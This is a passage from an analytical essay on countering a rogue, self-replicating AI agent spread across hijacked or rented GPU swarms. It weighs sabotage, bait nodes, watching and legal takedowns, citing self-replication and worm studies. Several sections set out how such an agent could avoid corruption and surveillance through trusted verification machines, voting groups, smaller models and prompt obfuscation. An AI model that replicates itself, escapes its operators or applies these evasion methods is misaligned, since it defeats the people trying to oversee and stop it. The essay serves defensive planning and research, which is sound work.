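A copy on a weak machine therefore depended entirely on answers from elsewhere. In the 15 runs, all those answers came from a shared pool of 30 laboratory GPUs rather than from captured machines, because the researchers had too few GPUs to equip every network. In a separate test, they gave the worm access to GPU machines and had it set up the model there, which worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Captured machines can evidently serve the model, but the main runs don't show how well a worm does when it relies on them.

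Guan and colleagues don't describe any test of whether an answer was correct. A copy of the worm repeated its request if the connection timed out or its software couldn't read the reply, so a readable wrong answer would have passed. Other parts of the design would have limited the damage. For example, the software confirmed that the worm had completed each phase of its work before it moved to the next. The researchers withheld parts of the design, which may include checks they didn't mention.

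The route the answers took was another weakness. Each copy sent its questions to the copy that had created it, which passed them back the same way until they reached the first machine, and the answers returned along the same route. The worm didn't encrypt its traffic, so anyone who controlled a machine along the route could have changed the answers without owning a GPU. Answers for a fifth-generation copy passed through four other captured machines. If defenders had controlled a tenth of the captured machines, about 34% of those answers would have crossed at least one of theirs. An agent could easily close this gap by having the GPU machines sign their answers, and defenders would then have to control a GPU machine to change them.

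### Copies that carry their own model

The other study suggests the agent is much less dependent. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, asked agents to break into a machine, copy a complete model and its software there, and get the new copy to answer questions. An open model with 27 billion weights, running on a single GPU, succeeded in 33% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it installed an open model because it had no access to its own weights. Both figures exclude runs in which the model refused. The targets were easy, with one weakness each and no defences.

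In a further test, the 27-billion-weight model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes and had no human help after the first instruction.

Each copy ran the whole model on its own machine, so it needed no computation from other machines once it had started. Defenders might still own that machine, but they would then control only one copy. If defenders own a tenth of an agent's machines, they can corrupt a tenth of its copies. In a swarm that splits the model into four stages, with the same share of nodes owned by defenders, 34% of requests would pass through at least one defender's node.

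The agent therefore depends on strangers only when its copies run on machines too weak for the model, or when the model is too large for any one machine. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs can hold roughly 300 billion weights at 16 bits each, or more than a trillion at 4 bits. An agent would have to split its model across machines only if it needed a larger model or couldn't get such servers.

It's also unclear how much an agent gains from a larger model. In Air and colleagues' tests, an older model with 122 billion weights copied itself in 19% of runs, less often than the newer model with 27 billion. The difference could be due to chance, since each model had fewer than 50 runs, or to the different supporting software they used. Still, the result doesn't suggest that an agent needs the larger model to spread.

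### How many machines defenders would need

The damage defenders could do depends on their share of the answers, which can be much larger than their share of the machines. If the five GPU machines in Guan and colleagues' network had split all the questions equally, a single bait machine among them would have supplied 20% of the answers while making up 3% of the network.

A government could afford the hardware to run a tenth of the nodes in a larger swarm. If the swarm had 1,000 other nodes, the government would need 111, which would cost about $5,300 a day at an assumed $2 per GPU per hour.

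Getting the agent to choose these machines is harder. If it hijacks its hardware, defenders have to compete with every vulnerable GPU machine it can find. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years. If 150,000 of these were open to attack and the agent chose GPUs at random, defenders would need about 16,700 bait GPUs, costing $800,000 a day, to supply a tenth of its nodes.

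Ordinary security work would make the bait more effective. If owners patched half of the 150,000 vulnerable machines, the same amount of bait would make up 18% of what the agent could capture, up from 10%.

However, defenders would have to prepare the bait early. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants acted as a US National Security Council committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. If a government first considered bait machines at such a meeting, it would probably be too late to place thousands of them.

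Defenders can more easily get their nodes into a rogue agent's network if the agent rents machines or recruits volunteers, because they can offer it their own. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that defenders could supply nodes to an open swarm. Supplying them to a swarm of hijacked machines looks expensive, though not impossible.

### What checking would cost the agent

On hijacked hardware, the main drawback of checking for the agent is lost capacity. The table compares the agent's options when each node runs the whole model and a tenth of the nodes are hostile and working together. It uses the earlier finding that checking finished text is typically 3 to 25 times faster than writing it.

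| The agent's choice | Extra computation | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | None | Up to 10% |
| Ask three nodes and take the majority | 200% | Up to 2.8% |
| Have a second, untrusted node check the text | 4–33% | About 1% |
| Check the text on a trusted machine | 4–33% | Only changes that the check can't distinguish from rounding |

Sending each request to three nodes cuts the swarm's capacity to a third. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) warns that consensus among several agents greatly multiplies token use. Guan and colleagues' worm took five days to reach half the network. If GPU time set that pace, tripling every request could have stretched this to about fifteen days. Repeating requests would therefore slow an agent considerably even if doing so caught every wrong answer.

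In a layer-split swarm, defenders could also weaken the vote by concentrating their nodes at one stage. Suppose each of four stages has 100 honest nodes and the defenders have 20 nodes to add. Placing five at each stage would let them win at least one three-node vote in 2.6% of requests, while placing all 20 at one stage would raise that to 7.4%. Without voting, the two arrangements would expose almost the same share of requests to the defenders' nodes, about 17%.

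The agent does much better by checking answers on a trusted machine. Such a machine can write one machine's worth of answers, or in the same time check the output of 3 to 25 strangers' nodes. If a tenth of those nodes' answers are wrong, the agent still gets 2.7 to 22.5 machines' worth of good answers. Strangers' nodes stay worthwhile until two thirds of their answers are wrong at the slower checking speed, or 96% at the faster speed.

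The trusted machine can check answers even if it is too slow to serve the model. A machine that loads BLOOM's weights from disk at 3 GB per second needs about two minutes for each pass through the model. Writing a 500-token answer would take 500 passes, or more than 16 hours, but checking it takes only one. During that pass, a GPU that performs 50 trillion operations per second could process about 16,000 tokens, enough for several answers and their prompts. The agent could wait two minutes to check important answers and accept the rest unchecked.

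The defenders' best hope against this is to make changes as small as the rounding differences between honest nodes, as in Shi and colleagues' attack. That attack is the strongest evidence that sabotage could go unnoticed. But an agent can set the random seed for its own requests, so a trusted machine can also check the choice of tokens, as in Token-DiFR. That check should reveal sabotage that changes the answer much, even if the agent can't tell which node to drop.

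The agent's position is much worse if no trusted machine can store the model or run through it fast enough. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 20 TB at 16 bits per weight, and one pass through it from a single disk would take almost two hours. The agent would then have to ask other nodes to check the work, and those might be hostile too. If a tenth of nodes are hostile, the node that wrote an answer and the one that checked it are both hostile 1% of the time.

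### A task with 200 steps

A 1% error rate sounds harmless, but agents work in long sequences, and a mistake in one step can spoil the rest. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each step has a 1% chance of corruption, and the agent never recovers from a corrupted step. It finishes correctly with probability

0.99^200 ≈ 13%.

This is the most attractive argument for sabotage, because defenders with a tenth of the nodes could ruin most long tasks even though the agent had a second node check every answer. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent never recovers. If it notices and repairs a share q of the corrupted steps, the chance becomes

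(1 − 0.01 · (1 − q))^200.

| Corrupted steps that the agent repairs | Chance of finishing correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Half | 37% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

No one seems to have measured q for deliberate corruption. It probably varies a lot between tasks. The fault is obvious immediately when a program doesn't run, but a false statement in a long summary may never cause a visible failure.

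Even when the agent can't tell which step went wrong, it can test its results periodically. If it checks only at the end and starts over after each failure, it needs about 1,490 steps on average to complete the 200-step task. If a reliable test every 20 steps lets it redo only the last 20, it needs about 245. The sabotage then adds 22% to the agent's work instead of making most of its tasks fail.

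Guan and colleagues' worm spread to most of the network even though only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, because other copies tried again after a failure. The failures were mostly due to faulty code written by the model. If attempts are independent, three at 44% have an 82% chance of at least one success. If sabotage halved the rate to 22%, the worm would need seven attempts for the same chance, which would slow it down but not stop it. The sabotage might also go undetected, since the worm already fails so often for ordinary reasons.

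Retrying doesn't help when an action can't be undone. If a corrupted answer makes the agent send its money to the wrong account or delete its only copy of a password, a later test will come too late. Defenders would gain most by corrupting these decisions, but the agent also has the most reason to check them, and checking a few takes very little work.

### Whether the agent can find a machine it trusts

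An agent needs only one safe machine to check important answers, so it doesn't have to move its whole operation to safe hardware. If it escaped from a company's servers, it might still control one that nobody has noticed. It could also rent a server under a false name. The hosting company could interfere, but only if it knew which customer was the agent.

Hijacked machines are less safe, because any of them could be bait. The agent can reduce this risk by choosing a fixed group of nine and using their majority verdict. If a tenth of the available machines are hostile, the group has about a 0.09% chance of including at least five hostile ones. The agent takes that risk only once, whereas picking a new group of nine for each of 200 steps would give it about a 16% chance of getting at least one bad group. However, a fixed group is easier for defenders to find and attack. Having nine machines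 check every answer would also take 36% to 300% more computation, so the agent would probably use the group only for important decisions.

An agent could also switch to a smaller model that fits on machines it trusts. It would lose some ability, but Air and colleagues' results suggest it could still copy itself. Defenders might be satisfied with that outcome, since the agent would at least lose its best model.

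So the premise that the agent has nowhere to retreat to seems weak in general. It's most plausible for an agent that needs a very large model, owns no hardware and gets all its machines from strangers. Defenders who want to create that situation should look for the machine the agent trusts, because shutting it down would weaken every check that relies on it and so make sabotage possible.

### Sabotage compared with removal

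Defenders who join a rogue swarm also give it computing power. A node that corrupts one answer in ten still supplies nine good ones. Sabotage is therefore worthwhile only if the bad answers harm the agent more than the good ones help it.

Suppose a bad answer wastes w steps of work. A node that corrupts a share c of its answers does more harm than good if

c > 1 / (w + 1).

If the agent discovers the problem only at the end of a 200-step task, w is about 200, and the node needs to corrupt just over 0.5% of its answers. If the agent tests its work every 20 steps, the node has to corrupt almost 5%. If the agent checks every answer immediately, w is little more than the work of asking again, so the node has to corrupt about half of its answers, which would expose it quickly. Careful testing by the agent therefore forces defenders to choose between helping it and getting caught.

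Defenders have a better chance against swarms that split a model's layers across nodes. In a chain of 22 equal stages, one node does 1/22 of the work for each request but can ruin the whole result. Even if the agent notices immediately, the other 21 nodes' work is wasted.

If defenders instead remove a machine, the agent simply loses that machine's work and has to find another. But defenders have to find all of the machines. In one run, Guan and colleagues accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm. They stopped every copy except one they missed, and that copy used the passwords to spread through the network again. This shows that an incomplete clean-up may achieve little, though they left the run out of their main results because a real worm wouldn't normally start with those passwords.

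Sabotage doesn't solve that problem, because copies that never use a defender's node would escape it too. But it can reach copies that defenders haven't located or can't shut down, as long as those copies send requests to the defenders' nodes. It might also slow an agent while others look for its machines.

Removal works best when the network has a single point of failure. According to GovAI's *Report Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, an accidental kill switch stopped the WannaCry worm of 2017 after seven hours. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that if one GPU machine were lost, its requests would go to the others. Defenders would have to remove many machines from a network like that at about the same time, as they did with GameOver Zeus.

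Removal looks better than sabotage for machines that defenders have found and can disconnect. Removal is certain to reduce the agent's computing power, needs no disguise, and can't accidentally help the agent. The case for sabotage is stronger when defenders can attract an agent's requests but can't reach the machines that send them.

### Digital vermin, hunter-killers and false information

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, considers three other measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might take quickly and alone. Two are extreme: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and shutting down the internet. The third is to release specialised AI tools, which could take two forms.

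"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines that a rogue AI uses and use up their computing power on useless calculations. To compete, they would have to break into those machines and change their own code as the AI reacted. Vermeer suggests including a kill switch, but notes that the rogue AI might find it and shut them down.

A "hunter/killer AI" would spread in a similar way, but would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer doubts that it could have enough freedom to defeat a capable opponent and still stay under human control. It might have an important advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal hardware piece by piece.

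Corrupting the agent's answers isn't among the paper's options, and it's a more modest idea than either tool. The defenders' software would stay on machines they own, so they wouldn't have to release anything that spreads, and they could stop it by switching those machines off. But it would affect only the requests that reach those machines, and it couldn't delete copies elsewhere. Bait nodes also supply the agent with computing power, whereas vermin take it away.

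Vermeer concludes that AI tools seem more likely to work than the other two options but remain highly speculative. Sabotage from inside is at least as speculative, but would probably do less harm if it failed. Vermeer also recommends planning before a crisis, and that advice applies equally to bait machines.

Misleading the agent through what it reads may be more practical than corrupting its computation, and it doesn't require defenders to supply GPUs. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes research in which defenders place false content where an attacking agent will find it, such as in documents or the output of a tool. The agent's model then runs correctly on false information. Majority votes, fingerprints and even cryptographic proofs would confirm the result, because they check the computation and not the truth of the prompt.

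Defenders could combine the two methods in a design like Guan and colleagues', where copies of the agent shared the passwords they found. A bait machine that runs a copy could pass false information to the other copies without changing any activations. They would have to test each claim themselves, for instance by trying the password, and some claims are much harder to test than a password.

### Whether publishing better checks also helps rogue swarms

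Research on verification reduces whatever value sabotage may have, because a rogue agent can use the same checks as a university. The checks that need the least computation are the easiest for an agent to adopt, since they require only the model's weights and one trusted computer. A paper that exposes a flaw in a check helps the operators of honest swarms fix it, but it also helps a rogue agent do the same.

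That's a reason for some caution, but the case for publishing is stronger. Majority voting and spot checks have been public for decades, and anyone can already download the TopLoc software. An agent capable of running its own swarm could probably write a similar check itself. Keeping improvements secret would mainly hurt honest clients, who face cost-cutting nodes today, to preserve a method of sabotage that nobody has shown to work. Sabotage is also least effective against an agent with one trusted machine, and such an agent can manage with the methods that are already public.

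The ethics statement by Guan and colleagues is the closest example of how to handle this kind of research. Before publishing their results, they informed several Canadian government bodies, and they withheld details that would help someone build the worm. They plan to release their test network publicly, and their university is setting up a process to give vetted researchers access to the worm.

Their worm is an attack tool, though, so withholding parts of it does little harm to honest users. The equivalent secret in verification would be a way to get past a widely used check. Defenders who found one might want to save it for a rogue swarm, but until they used it, every honest swarm with the same check would remain exposed, and a criminal might discover the flaw independently. Telling the developers so they can fix it seems the better default.

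Researchers can also favour methods that help honest swarms more than rogue ones. A university can use deposits backed by contracts, certificates tied to real identities and appeals to an outside authority, but these are much less useful to an agent hiding from the authorities. A faster way to check a huge model on one cheap computer would help honest and rogue swarms about equally, and it would remove the situation in which sabotage is currently most likely to work.

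## Watching, side effects and legal authority

Defenders with a node inside a rogue swarm could sabotage the agent's work, withdraw the node at a moment of their choosing, or serve the agent honestly and read what it sends. Votes, fingerprints, audits and proofs all test whether a node's results are correct, so a node that serves honestly while watching passes them all.

Withdrawing their nodes is the defenders' simplest option and usually the weakest. A Petals client that loses a node finds another and continues. Borzunov and colleagues explain that if every node serving some layers leaves at once, remaining nodes switch to those layers. Withdrawal would therefore mainly hurt an agent with no spare machines.

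Petals' recovery procedure also helps watchers, because a defender's node that joins halfway through a task still receives the activations for the earlier part.

### What a node can read

A node that runs the whole model needs the prompt as text, so its owner can read it. A node in a chain receives activations, which look like meaningless numbers, but Petals' developers warned that nodes holding the first layers could turn them back into words. Later work suggests that nodes holding other layers could do this too.

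Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, built a local swarm with the Petals software and tried to recover prompts from the activations at different depths. The activation at each position depends on all the text up to that point, but far more on the token at that position than on earlier ones. When they changed "dog" to "cat" in a sentence, the activation for that word changed a lot, while those for the following words changed little. Activations for the same token therefore form clusters, and a small neural network can learn which cluster belongs to which token.

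To train that network, the attacker sends known text through the swarm and records the activations that reach its own node. The table shows the share of tokens recovered from Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion weights and 32 layers. The test texts vary between rows, so small differences in the share recovered mean little.

| Text the attacker sent first | After layer 1 | After layer 17 | After layer 32 |
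|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million tokens, similar to the target prompts | Over 90% | Over 90% | Over 90% |
| 73 million tokens, from a different source | 97% | 84% | 81% |
| 513,000 random tokens | Almost 100% | 60% | 31% |
| 32,000 random tokens | 92% | 40% | 14% |

Luo and colleagues consider 40% enough to reveal a prompt's main ideas. So a node anywhere in the chain can read most of the text, given a large enough training set.

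Defenders couldn't copy this method exactly, because in a rogue swarm only the agent sends prompts. But if the agent uses a public model, defenders can run their own copy and collect as many examples as they like. If it uses a company's secret model, the company could do this for them. Defenders who held only a middle stage of an unknown model would probably have no way to collect examples.

With the weights, they could also reconstruct a single prompt from the activations a node receives. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Does the Server See?* They start with random inputs, run them through the early layers, and adjust them until the result matches the node's activations. They then replace each input with the nearest real token. Using activations taken after five blocks of layers, this method recovered more than 99% of the tokens in general questions sent to a 30-billion-weight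 model.

The method takes about seven minutes per prompt for an 8-billion-parameter model on a consumer GPU, with prompts averaging 36 tokens. An agent's prompts can run to many thousands of tokens. The trained network is better suited to long prompts because it processes each position separately, so they are no harder per token than short ones.

Such prompts could reveal a lot, because an agent typically sends its model its instructions, a record of its work so far and the latest output from its tools. One intercepted request might contain stolen passwords, the addresses of other machines and the agent's next target.

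Watching also takes far fewer nodes than sabotage. If defenders hold 1% of the nodes at each of four stages and the agent picks nodes at random for every request, they see about 4% of its requests. Over 100 requests, they have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. If they used the same nodes for sabotage, about 96% of the requests would be unaffected.

### Whether the agent can hide its text

An agent that suspects it is being watched has several defences, all with serious drawbacks. It could encrypt the whole computation so that nodes work on data they can't read. Luo and colleagues cite one such method that takes 14 minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight model. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost five days.

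Adding random noise takes less computation, but noise strong enough to hide the prompt also ruins the answer. When Luo and colleagues added it to GPT-2's inputs, the share of tokens recovered fell from over 94% to 5–7%, and the model began repeating the word "The".

Fan and colleagues get a better trade-off with PriPert, which removes the parts of the activation that help an attacker most. When PriPert set half of the entries to zero, their attack on the 30-billion-weight model recovered less than half of the prompt, compared with about 96% when the smallest half were set to zero instead. PriPert needs a trusted machine to run the first layers and about 4.4 seconds of processing per 1,000 tokens. It also makes answers less accurate. Another model rated their accuracy at 2.82 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.85 when PriPert removed only a tenth of the entries. A loss of that size in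 every step could damage a long task as much as sabotage would. Defenders might also recover more text by training their attack on activations that PriPert had altered.

Sealed hardware, called an enclave, would protect the prompt with less damage to the answers. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SecureInfer, a system that keeps the most revealing operations inside an enclave and sends the rest to an ordinary GPU. This is 3.7 times as fast as running everything in the enclave. But an agent that needs enclaves has fewer machines to choose from, and defenders who own a machine can physically attack its hardware.

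None of these defences is specific to rogue agents. A university that shares a swarm with strangers faces the same risk to its prompts, so Borzunov and colleagues' advice to use trusted servers or a private swarm still looks sound.

### What honest service gives the agent

A watcher has to do real work for the agent. Suppose defenders supply a share f of its computation, and the agent would otherwise run for D days before someone shut it down. If what they learn brings the shutdown forward to day D′, the agent does less work in total only if

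D′ < (1 − f) · D.

With D = 30, the watchers have to save more than three days if f = 10%, but only about seven hours if f = 1%. A few nodes are enough to see some of the requests, so defenders should keep their contribution small and use what they read to find the other machines.

This assumes that harm is proportional to computation, which is sometimes badly wrong. For example, a watcher may read a request that will help the agent break into a hospital in the next few minutes. Serving it honestly would keep the watcher's cover but help the attack. The defenders could instead warn the hospital, drop the request or corrupt it, and they would need to decide in advance who makes that choice.

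Defenders can watch for a week and then corrupt one important answer, but they can't easily go back to watching, because an agent that catches a node returning bad results will stop using it. I'd therefore favour watching first in most cases and saving sabotage for a moment when the defenders know what the agent is about to do.

That recommendation is weaker if the agent already suspects that defenders are watching it. It could put false plans in some prompts and see which ones the authorities react to.

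### When corrupted reasoning doesn't stop the agent

An agent given bad answers might do something different and equally harmful, whereas the case for sabotage assumes it would get less done. In an example of how this could happen, Fan and colleagues asked a small model why some people enjoy horror films and roller coasters, and added heavy noise to its activations. The model replied with a fluent explanation of whether an investment would be profitable.

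Milder corruption is harder to notice. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, zeroing the smallest 70% of entries lowered the accuracy score to 0.68 out of 4, from 2.20 with only 10% zeroed, but the style score fell only from 3.88 to 3.46. The test covered single answers to questions, not actions by an agent, and larger models may degrade differently. Still, an agent that trusted such answers would have no obvious reason to stop. It might delete the wrong files, attack a machine it would otherwise have left alone, or misjudge what a piece of industrial equipment does.

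Sabotage could also harm lawful users. If an agent uses a public volunteer swarm, the defenders' node will also receive requests from students and companies. Suppose 1% of requests come from the agent, and the defenders' software recognises 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag 95 from the agent and 99 from other users, so more than half of the sabotage would affect innocent people. The defenders would also have to read everyone's prompts to find the agent's requests.

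Any delay harms the owners of hijacked machines. At an assumed 700 watts per GPU and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, two weeks of watching would cost the owners of 1,000 hijacked GPUs about $35,000 in electricity. They would also lose the use of their machines, and the agent might read or damage their data in the meantime. Sabotage can increase the electricity cost by making the agent repeat its work.

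Finally, a failed sabotage attempt may teach the agent to check more of its nodes' answers. Having a second node check every answer adds only 4–33% to the computation, so an agent that had skipped this to save time could easily start. If the agent's copies share what they learn, one failed attempt could stop the method from working for every other defender.

### Whose computer it is

A decoy on the defender's own hardware is the easiest case legally. People can generally connect their own computer to the internet, record what reaches it, and disconnect it when they like. Privacy law may limit what they do with other users' prompts, and a defender who knowingly helps with a crime in order to keep watching may need official permission.

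Changing software on a stranger's computer can be illegal, even if an agent has already hijacked the computer. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally damaging another person's computer without authorisation, and it defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data. The owner of a hijacked machine is a victim, and the hijacking doesn't give anyone else permission to break in.

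Corrupted activations fall between these cases. The defender computes them on its own machine in reply to the agent's request, but the agent may be running on a hospital's hijacked server, which turns the wrong numbers into text and then commands. A court could see the defender as running a decoy that gave an intruder false data, or as sending harmful data to a victim's computer. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so the uncertainty is greatest for private companies and researchers.

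### What courts allowed in the PlugX clean-up

US courts have authorised the removal of PlugX from strangers' machines. PlugX is a malicious program that hackers paid by the Chinese government used to control computers and steal information. In September 2023, according to Courthouse News, the French security company Sekoia found the server that the hackers used to control infected machines. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that Sekoia took over the server's internet address for $7. Over six months, Sekoia saw connections from 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries.

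Sekoia could have sent the infected machines a command to remove the program. SecurityWeek reports that, because of the legal implications, Sekoia instead gave its data to national authorities and asked them to decide. The company evidently considered it acceptable to watch from its own server but not to delete files on other people's computers.

In the United States, the FBI got the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced that the operation had by then deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. The heading of the department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth warrant describes the operation as a "search and seizure" of infected computers.

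The intervention was narrow. The FBI used a command that PlugX already had for deleting itself, and tested it beforehand. The FBI concluded that the command would not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of their files.

The owners learned of the operation through their internet providers. US investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify people after a remote search, according to the drafting committee's note in *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2016). Courts can allow a delay if immediate notice might do harm, and The Record reports that the government postponed public disclosure of the PlugX operation until January. The committee left some constitutional questions to later cases, including how precisely a warrant must describe the computers.

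A similar warrant to delete a rogue agent's software seems plausible if someone finds a command that removes it safely. Corrupting the agent's reasoning would be harder to justify. The FBI could predict what PlugX would do after receiving the command, but nobody can assure a judge that an agent with corrupted reasoning won't tamper with a hospital's files. Reading the agent's prompts on hijacked machines would also involve collecting content, which the PlugX operation avoided.

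Time is another problem. Almost a year passed between Sekoia's discovery and the first US warrant, but in Air and colleagues' test, an agent copied itself to machines in four countries in under three hours. So governments would need draft warrant applications and tested tools before an outbreak.

### What happens at a border

A US warrant doesn't give the FBI authority over a computer in Finland or India. The GameOver Zeus operation ran into the same limit when it needed Russian domains. To remove the PlugX malware, Sekoia built a website where each participating country could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, and that the legal work was harder than the technical work.

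That was a small fraction of the 90,000 to 100,000 addresses Sekoia had seen on a typical day. Removal also couldn't reach offline computers or infected USB drives that weren't plugged in. A rogue agent could survive in any country that declined to take part, then return from there.

Decoys avoid part of this problem, because a decoy node in one country can serve an agent whose other machines are elsewhere. The node's owner can switch it off without asking a foreign court. But sending a deliberately wrong answer to a hijacked computer abroad may break the law there, even if the sender's own government approves.

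### When nobody knows who is attacking

All of this assumes that defenders know they are facing a rogue agent. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises, published in October 2025, participants did not know this at first. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times with about 50 people in total, roughly a third of them current or former US officials. In the first half, hijacked vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

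Participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government could hardly prepare to confront China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

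Sabotage carries the same risk, because a swarm that looks like a rogue agent's might belong to a foreign intelligence service, which could treat the corruption of its systems as an attack. Watching is safer at this stage and might help identify the culprit. The prompts could contain an operator's instructions, and the weights on a captured node could show which model the agent uses. Participants wanted this sort of evidence, including captured copies of the AI to study. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since a state could write prompts that make its own agent look uncontrolled.

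Participants also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Running a few nodes to watch the network would fit with those steps better than sabotage would. But fear of another attack pushed participants towards more aggressive action, and a government under that pressure may be unwilling to leave an agent running while it gathers evidence.

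Participants in all four exercises wanted to strike back once they knew the attacker was an AI, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for rules of engagement to be written in advance. The exercises show what people in these roles would want to do, but didn't test whether it would work.

They disagreed about whether civilians should help. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response. Private sabotage of a rogue swarm could also interfere with the response. If volunteers corrupted a swarm without coordinating with police who were secretly watching it, the agent might drop the police's nodes along with the volunteers'.
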